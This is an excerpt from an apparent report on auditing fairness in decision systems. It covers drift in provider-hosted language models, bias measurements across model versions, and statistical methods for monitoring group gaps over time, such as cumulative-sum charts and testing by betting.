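The reasons staff record are the weakest of these data. Bail hearings in large American cities last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), so judges have little time to explain their decisions and may pick whichever reason sounds most acceptable. An assessor can still check whether staff apply a reason consistently. If judges cite unstable housing to detain people from group A but release people from group B in similar housing, the stated reason does not explain the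 difference in treatment.

A log may contain too few cases to assess individual staff members. If staff override about a quarter of recommendations, measuring the difference in override rates between two groups to within 8 percentage points takes roughly 225 cases per group with the same recommendation. In Kentucky, only 114 of 433 judges had made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law. Pooling judges within a region gives larger samples but can hide a change in one courtroom.

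These studies all concern tools that give staff a number, a risk level or a standard recommendation. A language model may instead give an official a written summary of a case that suggests a decision without explicitly recommending one, so the institution cannot readily count how often officials depart from a recommendation. It would have to save the exact text that the official read. It could also have the model produce a separate recommendation, but Kentucky's experience suggests that adding one would itself change what officials decide.

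## Language models changed by their providers

Unlike an organisation that builds its own scoring model, one that rents a language model doesn't decide when the model changes. It sends each case to a provider such as OpenAI or Google under a model name, and the provider can change the model behind that name, or withdraw it, without the organisation's consent. Once a provider retires a model, its customers can't run it again, so an assessor loses the frozen model needed for comparison.

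*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. Version drift is a change in how the provider delivers the same model, such as new hardware, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights. Product drift is a change in which model a name refers to, including that model's retirement. In October 2026, for example, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Users may see no sign of either kind of drift in the answers unless the provider shuts the model down altogether.

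An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. None of the study's seven kinds of task involved decisions about people.

Providers also make changes without announcing them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints (models as offered by particular companies) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of nearly one per endpoint per year, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which the companies hosted but anyone can download. Two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. An organisation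 can avoid unannounced changes by running downloaded weights on its own machines.

### The same audit on three dates

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each request described a start-up with an AI language-learning tool and asked whether the model would invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed between requests. The names signalled gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest had attended less prestigious universities in the same countries. This gave 216 founder profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times.

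Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six in October 2026. In the October wave, the models also judged five other start-ups. The three waves totalled 248,400 requests.

By the second wave, Facchini could still use only one of the four original models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used for the audit. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 but announced in October that it would shut the model down in January 2027.

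GPT-4.1 offered more money to founders from elite universities in both years, but the average gap fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Facchini mostly reports gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By this measure, the elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and a premium of 0.30 for French over White American names disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38 and the French premium was 0.07, so both changed much less in those five weeks than over the year.

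The evidence that GPT-4.1 itself changed is suggestive but not conclusive. Facchini tested nine effects of gender, origin and university together and found that their pattern differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but joint tests tend to give p-values that are too small with only 36 names. When Facchini treated the names as the sample, rather than the thousands of answers, and corrected for the nine comparisons, no single effect differed significantly. The study could reliably detect a change in the elite premium only if it was at least about 0.18, nearly twice the change it found.

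The cause is also uncertain. The prompts were identical in both years, but the 2025 records lack the label OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the model.

The next table compares the elite premium in each original model and its successor. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day in September 2026, but tested each of the other original models a year before its successor.

| Original and successor | Gap in original | Gap in successor | d in original | d in successor |
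|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Whether a gap grew can depend on the measure. Mistral's gap fell by almost a fifth in euros but more than doubled in d, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled in euros but barely changed in d. The overall pattern of effects differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs, but the change in the elite premium remained significant only for DeepSeek after correction for all 36 comparisons.

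DeepSeek's premium for elite founders also shifted from how much funding to give to whether to fund at all. The gap between elite and other founders in the share funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

Some models' answers changed within five weeks under the same model name. The elite premium in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the share of its answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 5% to 28%. The premium in GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so that model may be unstable. These changes weaken the evidence that GPT-4.1 changed over the year, because a single repeat can't show how much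 a model normally varies.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the public documents of the companies that supplied the models.

| Company | Notice promised before retiring a standard model | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
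| Anthropic | 60 days | Has not retired the model tested |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not documented for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral therefore gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a particular model, although large customers may have privately negotiated better terms. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit.

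The periods that providers promise are all shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. EU law requires companies to monitor high-risk systems in use, but Facchini reads it as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini explains these findings with a theory of "evidence anchoring". It sorts audit results by whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and by who controls changes to the model. Rented language models, on this account, share biases that they learned from similar data, while each audit covers only one of them. The theory makes four claims about this situation:

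- The bias persists when the provider changes the model.
- The evidence about the audited model expires anyway.
- Neither the organisation nor its regulator can see when this happens.
- The organisation therefore has to answer for a model it doesn't control, using evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

Facchini proposes either auditing whole classes of models or making providers announce changes and identify the model version in every answer.

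The elite premium fits the claim of persistence. It appeared in all 16 runs with the language-learning start-up, and in October it was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and start-up. But this was an easy test, since Facchini chose the premium partly because it was present in every model, and developed the theory after collecting the first two waves of data.

Racial bias in hiring has changed between model releases. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected white-named applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, selected Black-named applicants 0.6 points more often, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured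 white names. An auditor who assumed the 2023 result held for language models in general would have been wrong about even the direction of the bias in many later ones. Auditors therefore need to test separately whether each bias persists.

Whether old evidence is still usable depends on its purpose. A regulator could still have correctly concluded from the 2025 audit that these providers' models favoured elite founders, but the audit would have been useless for enforcing a limit on the size of the gap.

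Chauvin and colleagues showed that outsiders can detect many changes to a language model by sending it the same request repeatedly, though a single answer doesn't reveal a change.

### Changes from one generation to the next

Organisations often assume that a new version of a model will be about as fair as the last. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three successive versions of each of four open-weight model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Every version answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety, with each question worded in three ways.

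Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one version to the next. Fan and colleagues estimated how much of this could be chance by simulating versions with the same underlying accuracy. The simulated scores moved by an average of 2.22 points. Almost half of the real changes (47.5%) were for the worse.

Fairness scores changed the most. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, Qwen's score rose from 41% to 65% and then fell to 43% in the next version. This score measures accuracy, however, so a rise could partly reflect better reading comprehension rather than less bias.

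Fan and colleagues limit their conclusion to small models (up to 12 billion parameters) and to their own versions of the benchmarks, four of which differed from the standard ones. They did not test other samples of questions. They don't treat the 2.22 points as a formal test of significance, because the simulation assumed that results from different wordings and versions were independent. New versions often differed from old ones in size, training and prompt format at once, so the study can't show what caused the changes. Organisations that host these models themselves can keep the old version until they have tested the new one.

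Stereotypes also changed unevenly across five generations of OpenAI models. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had each model invent 10,000 people and measured how strongly each person's name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were linked to social class, education, occupation and interests. On their scale, 0 means no link and anything above 1 is very strong.

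| Model | Average of all 16 links | Ethnicity and occupation | Gender and social class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

The average fell until GPT-4o and then rose above its starting point, although the link between gender and social class was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. Sample size is unlikely to explain the differences, because most results barely changed when Cao and colleagues varied the number of invented people from 5,000 to 20,000 for the GPT-5 and Mistral models.

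The scale counts any link between identity and social position, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more harmful stereotypes. GPT-5 gave 22% of its lesbian characters jobs in IT, compared with an average of about 4% in earlier OpenAI models. This increase runs against a common stereotype, but it still raises the score if other groups get such jobs at different rates. Inventing characters is also a different task from judging people. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in hiring decisions by GPT-5.4 mini, so a provider's models can look more biased over time on one task and less biased on another.

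### Telling a real change from noise

Language models often give different answers to the same question because they choose each word partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this affects medical decisions. They gave 16 invented patient cases to a clinical agent, a model that works through triage, tests and treatment in steps, and ran each case ten times without changing anything.

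The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision the agent had no criteria for. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate the instability floor. An audit needs to measure it for the exact model and settings in use.

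Auditors can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of zero, three of four models on the researchers' own computer always repeated the same decisions, but a hosted model's repeated decisions still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main agent's noise, but this method tests a majority-vote system, which may not be the one the organisation uses.

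Many audits change only a person's name or group and count how often the decision flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no decision on one case,

expected flip rate = average floor + (difference in the chance of a yes)²

Suppose a model approves an applicant 90% of the time under one name and 80% under another. If an auditor sends the same request twice, the two answers differ 18% of the time with the first name and 32% with the second, an average of 25%. If the auditor changes the name between requests, the answers differ 26% of the time. That is only one point above the average, so an auditor who counted differing answers would probably miss the ten-point gap in approval rates.

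In 18% of pairs only the first name is approved, and in 8% only the second, so the first name's approval rate is ten percentage points higher. The flip rate doesn't show this gap because it counts flips in both directions together, so a flip rate near the floor is not evidence of equal treatment.

The same formula applies to flips between two dates. To tell whether a group gap has changed, an auditor needs to run the whole audit several times on each date. If three runs in one week gave gaps of 3, 5 and 7 points, a single result of 8 points six months later would be weak evidence of a change.

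Auditors must also keep the prompts the same, including the order of any candidates. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction. But the models favoured the first candidate on a list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. If an auditor listed group A first one year and group B first the next, the gap could appear to reverse even if the model hadn't changed.

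The auditor should log each answer's date, settings, requested model name and any version label that the provider returns. Labels alone are not enough, since the answers from Claude Fable 5.1 changed while its label stayed the same.

Chauvin and colleagues' method can cheaply signal that a model may have changed. Every hour it sends the model the single letter "x", records the probabilities of the possible first words of the reply, and compares these over two successive days. This would cost about $0.14 a year for GPT-4.1, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

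*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for detecting changes in a model from its replies alone. It finds prompts for which two or more replies are almost equally likely, so a small change in the model alters how often each reply appears. These prompts differ between models and may stop working after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) therefore proposes one fixed set of prompts for all models. None of these methods measures gaps between groups, so a detected change is a reason to repeat the fairness audit.

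When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the organisation has until the shutdown date to run the old model and its successor on the same cases on the same day. After that, it can compare the successor only with the old model's saved answers.

When a provider changes a language model, an assessment should compare decisions as well as gaps between groups, since a new model can change many decisions without changing a gap. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole set. Yet the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

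### Audits of current models

Recently published audits often cover older models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), published in November, found that five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for male versions of the same résumés. Two of the five were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, from 2023 and 2024. The newest model in the persona audit is GPT-5, and OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026.

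Facchini's second wave used recent models, but Google replaced one of them within a month, and by December OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer flagship models. Facchini's audit is the only one of these fairness audits that tested the same model names on more than one date. For the newer models it tested, those dates were five weeks apart.

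## Monitoring group gaps while a system runs

A monitor is software that recalculates the gaps between groups as new decisions and outcomes arrive, and alerts someone when a gap meets a preset condition. An institution that relies on annual audits can miss a harmful change for up to a year. A monitor can find it within weeks, but only if the institution learns the outcomes that quickly.

### From a decision to an alarm

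In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They tested the monitor by replaying the records of defendants whom Broward County, Florida, screened in 2013 and 2014.

The monitor receives screening events, which contain the date and the defendant's ID, group and score, and reoffending events, which contain the date and the ID. It links the two by ID and adds each defendant to their group's totals 730 days after screening, because COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years. Every day it recalculates each group's true-positive and false-positive rates, counting scores above 6 as high risk, and sends an alert if either rate differs between groups by more than 10 percentage points.

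The first few cases could make these rates swing wildly, so the monitor adds imaginary cases to each group:

estimated rate = (people flagged + prior rate × weight) / (people + weight)

In the COMPAS test, the prior rate was 50% and the weight was 100. Suppose the score flags 8 of the first 10 people in group A and 3 of the first 10 in group B. The raw gap is 50 points, but the estimates are 52.7% and 48.2%, so the monitor does not alert. But the estimated gap between small groups also stays below the alert limit for a long time. With 50 people in each group and raw rates of 60% and 40%, the estimated gap is only 6.7 points.

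The imaginary cases reduce early false alarms but don't limit their total number. With one choice of settings in simulated university admissions, a rule designed to keep acceptance rates equal still set off 1,031 alerts over 2,000 runs of 100 applicants.

On the COMPAS data, the monitor had no results for two years, then raised its first alert less than a month later. Baumeister and colleagues consider the wait minor because courts use such tools for a long time. But the county had already scored every defendant in the data before that alert.

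Someone must then act on the alert. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) sends it to the model's developers with a list of the input features that contributed most to the gap. The developers can repair the data, retrain the model or adjust its scores. Cano and colleagues describe "enforcers", which change decisions automatically to keep a measure within a target range. The simplest enforcer chooses each outcome by checking whether the running average is above or below the target. It meets the target but ignores everything about the person, so an institution would need a much more selective rule, or a human decision, before changing how it treats people.

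### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart detects gaps that are slightly too large for several periods in a row. It keeps a running score, S, and updates it every period:

S = max(0, S + gap − allowance)

The allowance is the gap the institution tolerates. The chart alerts when S exceeds a limit. Suppose the allowance is 0.05 and the limit is 0.10.

| Period | Gap | Gap minus allowance | S |
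|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

S equals but does not exceed the limit in period four, so the chart does not alert until period five. A rule that judged each period separately and required a gap above 0.12 would have missed this drift. According to Narla (2026) in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring tool, judges periods separately. It alerts when the confidence interval for one period falls outside an allowed range.

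Resetting S to zero prevents good periods from delaying later alerts. Without the reset, two years of monthly gaps of zero would bring S down to −1.2, and a gap of 0.10 would then have to last more than two years to trigger an alert. A running average has a similar weakness. Cano and colleagues show that the nth decision can move it by at most 1/n, so after 10,000 decisions, one more can move it by only 0.01 percentage points.

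The allowance also has to account for chance. If a lender approves half of each group and each period includes 100 people per group, the measured gap will average about 5.6 points even though the true gap is zero. With an allowance of 5 points, S would tend to rise until the chart gave a false alarm, because the chart counts a gap in either direction as positive. An assessor can avoid this by running two charts, one for A's rate minus B's and one for B's minus A's, so that chance differences tend to cancel out within each chart.

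### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if an assessor runs it once on a fair system. If the assessor repeats the test every month on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in the first year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 71% over two years. Cano and colleagues similarly point out that a monitor whose error limit applies only to each moment separately will almost certainly be wrong at some point in an endless run. A stronger guarantee limits the chance that the monitor is ever wrong.

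*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compared its method with repeated tests on credit, census and insurance data. In a few cases, repeated uncorrected tests detected an unfair model sooner than its method did, but only with settings that also flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time.

An assessor could correct for repeated testing by halving the significance level each time, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. But the twelfth test would then require a p-value below about 0.00001, so the assessor could easily miss a gap that opened late.

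Chugg and colleagues' alternative, testing by betting, follows the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the system treats two groups differently. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. Each observation pairs one person from group A with one from group B, and changes the stake as follows:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The gambler uses only earlier observations to choose λ, which sets the size and direction of the bet. To test equal opportunity, the assessor pairs only qualified people.

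If both groups have the same approval rate, gains and losses cancel out on average whatever the value of λ, so the expected stake remains 1. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An assessor who raises an alert when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often they check or when they stop.

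Suppose a lender approves 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 60% in group B, and λ is 0.4. In 32% of pairs the lender approves only the applicant from A, and the stake grows by 40%. In 12% it approves only the applicant from B, and the stake shrinks by 40%. The stake would typically reach 20 after about 65 pairs. If the approval rates were 75% and 65%, reaching 20 would take about 250 pairs even with the best value of λ, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

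Testing by betting also works when the model or the population changes, as long as the resulting gap persists. In a test on census data, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 observations. The method kept false alarms within the chosen limit and performed better than the corrected repeated tests, some of which had false-alarm rates above 10%. But it may miss a gap that closes quickly, and an alert does not show how large the gap is.

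### When decisions change what is measured

A lender's decisions change its borrowers' credit scores, so a group's older scores may no longer describe it. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that corrects for this and estimates the current gap in average credit scores between two groups while a bank continues to lend to them.

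The method needs a rule for how each event changes a group's average. In the researchers' example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one, so each event changes the average of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor subtracts from each observed score the changes in the group's average before that observation. This makes all the scores comparable with those at the start. It then averages them and adds back all the changes so far:

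current average = average of (observed score − earlier changes) + total change so far

For example, if 300 people in a group of 1,000 have repaid and 100 have defaulted, the group's average has risen by 200/1,000 = 0.2 points. If the adjusted scores average 5.0, the current estimate is 5.2.

The monitor also gives a margin of error. For scores between 0 and c, with t observations from each group and an error probability of δ, the margin on the gap is

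2c × √(2 ln(4/δ) / t)

On a scale from 0 to 10, with a 5% error probability, this is about 3 points after 400 observations per group and 0.6 points after 10,000. Henzinger and colleagues note that a sharper formula is possible. Their guarantee applies to each moment separately, so alerting whenever the interval excludes zero would have the same problem as repeating ordinary tests.

In the lending simulation that Google released, the monitor's estimates matched the true gap. The monitor used no information about the bank's policy, so an outside watchdog could run one without access to the model.

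The monitor would still need a lot of data, including each person's score, group, loan decision and repayment. It would need all of this immediately, although real loans take years to repay. It also assumes that the people it observes are a random sample of their group, whereas real applicants choose when to apply. Running it also requires knowing how much each event changes a score.

Even an accurate estimate of the current gap does not predict future gaps. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can determine a system's long-run average without assumptions about how the system changes. For example, a lender that has refused everyone so far could start approving everyone tomorrow.

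### Two tests of cumulative-sum monitors

In *KAISEN* (July 2026), Roy, Girmachew and Chavan tested a cumulative-sum chart on simulated patients. They did 48 runs, using three random versions of the data for each of 16 diseases. The chart compared commercially insured patients with those who had no insurance or were on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. They measured the gap between the groups as the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

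The monitor calculated this gap for successive windows of 1,200 patients. It used the first eight windows to establish the normal gap and set the allowance 0.005 above it. From window 20, the researchers made the model miss more and more sick patients in the disadvantaged group. They tried alarm limits of about 4, 6 and 8 times the normal variation in the gap.

| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Average delay, in windows | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
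|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

With a delay of 2.5 windows, the faulty model scores about 3,000 patients before the alert. The average delays exclude changes that the monitor never detected, so they understate the drawbacks of a high limit.

No single limit worked well for all three versions of the data. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one version and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The version with the most missed changes had the noisiest gaps beforehand, which raised its alarm limit. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population may fail on another. They advise calibrating the limit on the population where the model is used and recalibrating when that population changes.

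A longer baseline would probably help too. An estimate of normal variation from eight windows is typically off by about a quarter, so a limit meant to be 6 times that variation could easily be 4.5 or 7.5 times.

Roy and colleagues also tested a diagnostic meant to tell whether a gap comes from a model that relies on misleading features or from unreliable outcome labels. It classified all 144 simulated cases correctly when the researchers gave it the right features to examine. When they gave it unrelated features, it found no material disparity in 36 of 48 cases and attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12, although the model was the cause in all 48. An institution investigating an alert should therefore also check the log of system updates and any changes in data recording.

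Narla's September 2026 study tested whether a monitor would detect when a correction wears off. It covers eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education, although two use the same law-school data. Narla corrected 21 models by setting a separate threshold for each group, then simulated a shift that returned each gap 60% of the way to its original size. The monitoring chart added up the amounts by which a gap exceeded 0.11 and alerted when the total passed 0.10.

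The chart alerted within two periods for nine models, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It alerted seven or eight periods into the shift for five others, and never for the remaining seven. For one of these seven, a model of student performance, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but not for long enough to set off an alert.

The early alerts are more useful because they show that an institution should start monitoring on the first day instead of assuming that a correction worked. The later alerts are weaker evidence. All five came from the law-school data, and Narla fixed the size of each shift in advance, so the test can't show how often real corrections wear off.

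### Late or missing outcomes

Bad outcomes often become known before good ones. A borrower can default in the first month, but a lender can't confirm that a two-year loan was repaid in full until the two years end. A monitor that counted outcomes as they arrived would therefore make recent borrowers look worse than they are. If a larger share of group A's loans were recent than group B's, the monitor would also show a false gap between the groups. The COMPAS monitor avoids this by waiting the same 730 days for everyone.

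While waiting, an institution can monitor scores, selection rates and staff overrides, which it knows immediately. FairCanary compares scores. It sorts each group's scores and divides them into equal parts, such as tenths, and for each part calculates

disparity = average score in group A − average score in group B

This method compares each part of group A's distribution with the matching part of group B's, such as the top tenth of A with the top tenth of B. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on a simulated model that predicted salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, they introduced an error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having a lower one. When they treated the whole distribution as a single part, the disparity between women and men went from $156 to −$8,677. This change is puzzlingly large, because the error lowered the predicted salaries of a fifth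 of the women by $20,000 each, which should lower the women's average by about $4,000. The disparity returned to its usual range on the third day, after the researchers removed the error.

A monitor of selection rates could have missed the error. With predictions above $100,000 counted as selections, the gap between groups reached only 8 points, below the 20-point limit that Ghosh and colleagues used for comparison. A limit below 8 points would have caught the error.

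Scores alone cannot show whether a gap between groups is a mistake, because one group's true risk may have risen. They also do not reveal concept shift. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure alongside others that require outcome data.

With selective labels, an institution never observes some outcomes unless it approves or investigates some cases at random. Chugg and colleagues show how to weight these randomly chosen cases in a betting test, although the test becomes much slower if some people were far more likely to be sampled than others.

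### Unrecorded group membership

Many institutions do not record the characteristics they need to compare groups. The simplest solution is to ask people for this information, explain why, and keep the answers away from the staff and models that make decisions. The European Commission's draft AI Act, which Ghosh and colleagues quote, proposed allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to monitor bias.

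An assessor who lacks data on group membership may have to infer it from a proxy such as a name or address. Errors in the proxy usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 80% of group B, and 80% of the people whom the proxy assigns to each group belong to it. The approval rates would appear to be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64% for A and 76% for B, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

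If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are correct + share of B labels that are correct − 1)

The assessor can estimate these shares by asking a sample of people which group they belong to, and then divide the measured gap by the number in brackets. They have to repeat the survey from time to time. If the proxy's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, perhaps because people had moved between neighbourhoods, the measured gap would shrink from 12 points to 8 with no change in how the lender treated anyone.

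The correction can still fail if the proxy's errors are related to decisions. For example, a proxy based on address may mostly identify members of A who live in poor neighbourhoods, and the lender may refuse them more often than other members of A.

### Small groups and many subgroups

A monitor can miss a serious gap in a small group. Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap in true-positive rates that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

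smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the assumed true-positive rate and n is the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group. In the simulation, the smallest age group had about 30 such patients, so with p at 30%, the smallest detectable gap was 33 points. The measured gap between age groups was 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but the sample was too small to establish that the model treated the groups equally. To detect a 5-point gap, a hospital would need about 1,300 patients with the disease in each group.

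Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to each result. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones, and identifies cases with too little data to draw any conclusion.

Small groups can also cause false alarms. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates, and the test data from the US census included a group of five people. For one corrected model, the gap was 0.373 across all groups but 0.078 among groups of at least 30, so the chart would not have alerted at deployment if Narla had left out the smaller groups. But if an institution leaves a group out permanently, nobody is monitoring how the system treats its members. The institution could exclude the group from the alarm but have staff review its cases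 individually.

The problem grows when assessors combine characteristics. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, the largest gap was 51 points between insurance groups and 70 points between combinations of race and insurance. But the smallest combination had about three patients with the disease on average, and the researchers did not test whether the gap was significant.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In testing by betting, the assessor can keep the total risk at 5% by raising the alarm level from 20 to 400. The wait for an alarm only about doubles, because the stake tends to grow exponentially when a gap exists.

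### Deciding which changes are harmful

An institution has to decide whether to compare a gap with its usual size or with a fixed standard. Roy and colleagues' monitor uses the usual size, which was about 20 points in their simulation, so it would rarely alert if the gap stayed there. Narla's monitor, which uses a fixed standard, would alert within two periods. An institution could run both, using the fixed standard to find existing unfairness and the comparison with the usual gap to find new problems.

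It must also decide how large a gap is worth acting on. With enough data, a betting test would eventually alert for a gap of a tenth of a point. Chugg and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε, to the bet:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B − ε))

A second bet covers gaps in the other direction, and the assessor raises an alert when either stake reaches 40. The alert takes much longer to come when the true gap is only slightly larger than the tolerance.

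Roy and colleagues choose what to monitor in a clinical model according to the harm each kind of error does. They recommend monitoring missed cases for models that predict sepsis or hospital readmission, since a missed patient may go without treatment or support. For sepsis, they would compare missed cases at a fixed alert rate, because too many false alerts can lead staff to ignore real ones. For models that predict death in hospital, they recommend monitoring calibration, because doctors use the predicted probability itself when they discuss care with families.

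A monitor that tracks only the gap can also miss harm to everyone. In Narla's study, one model for the online lender Lending Club predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4% and twice the actual default rate. Narla notes that the corrected model also used a different rule for balancing errors, which may explain part of the increase. A lender could catch such a change by setting an alert for each group's refusal rate.

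## Testing whether an update reduced a disparity

When monitoring reveals a wide gap between groups, an institution may update its model and then announce that the gap has narrowed. Ceross and Zhu test this claim by running the updated model and the frozen model on the same people. Comparing the gaps before and after the update is a poor test because the population may have changed too.

In each reporting period, such as a quarter, the auditor collects new cases with known outcomes and has both models score them. The auditor then takes the absolute gap under each model (its size, regardless of which group is ahead) and averages the differences:

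D = (1/T) × Σ (|updated gap| − |frozen gap|)

Here the sum runs over all T periods. A negative D means that the updated model had smaller gaps on average. Suppose that in the first quarter the gap in true-positive rates is 8 percentage points under the frozen model and 5 under the updated one, and that in the second quarter the gaps are 6 and 7. Then D is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 point, although the updated model had the larger gap in the second quarter.

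The auditor must compare the two models on cases that were not used to train either one or to decide when to update. Otherwise the test would favour a model that had learned from the same cases.

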